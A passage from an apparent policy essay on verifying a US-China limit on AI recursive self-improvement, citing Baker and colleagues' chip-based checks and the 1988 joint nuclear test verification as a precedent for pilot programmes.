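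A cap or pause would be worth very little to the United States without verification. If American companies complied and one Chinese laboratory did not, the United States would give up its lead without making anyone safer. Even the full set of checks would leave gaps, because Baker and colleagues consider only projects with thousands of chips. A limit on recursive self-improvement could fail if researchers found important improvements with much smaller experiments.

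Washington can't safely sign such a limit until the methods are better, but it can work on the methods before deciding whether it wants a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of tests. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the proposed devices. American companies could do both in their own data centres and learn, before any Chinese inspector arrived, what an inspector would be able to see.
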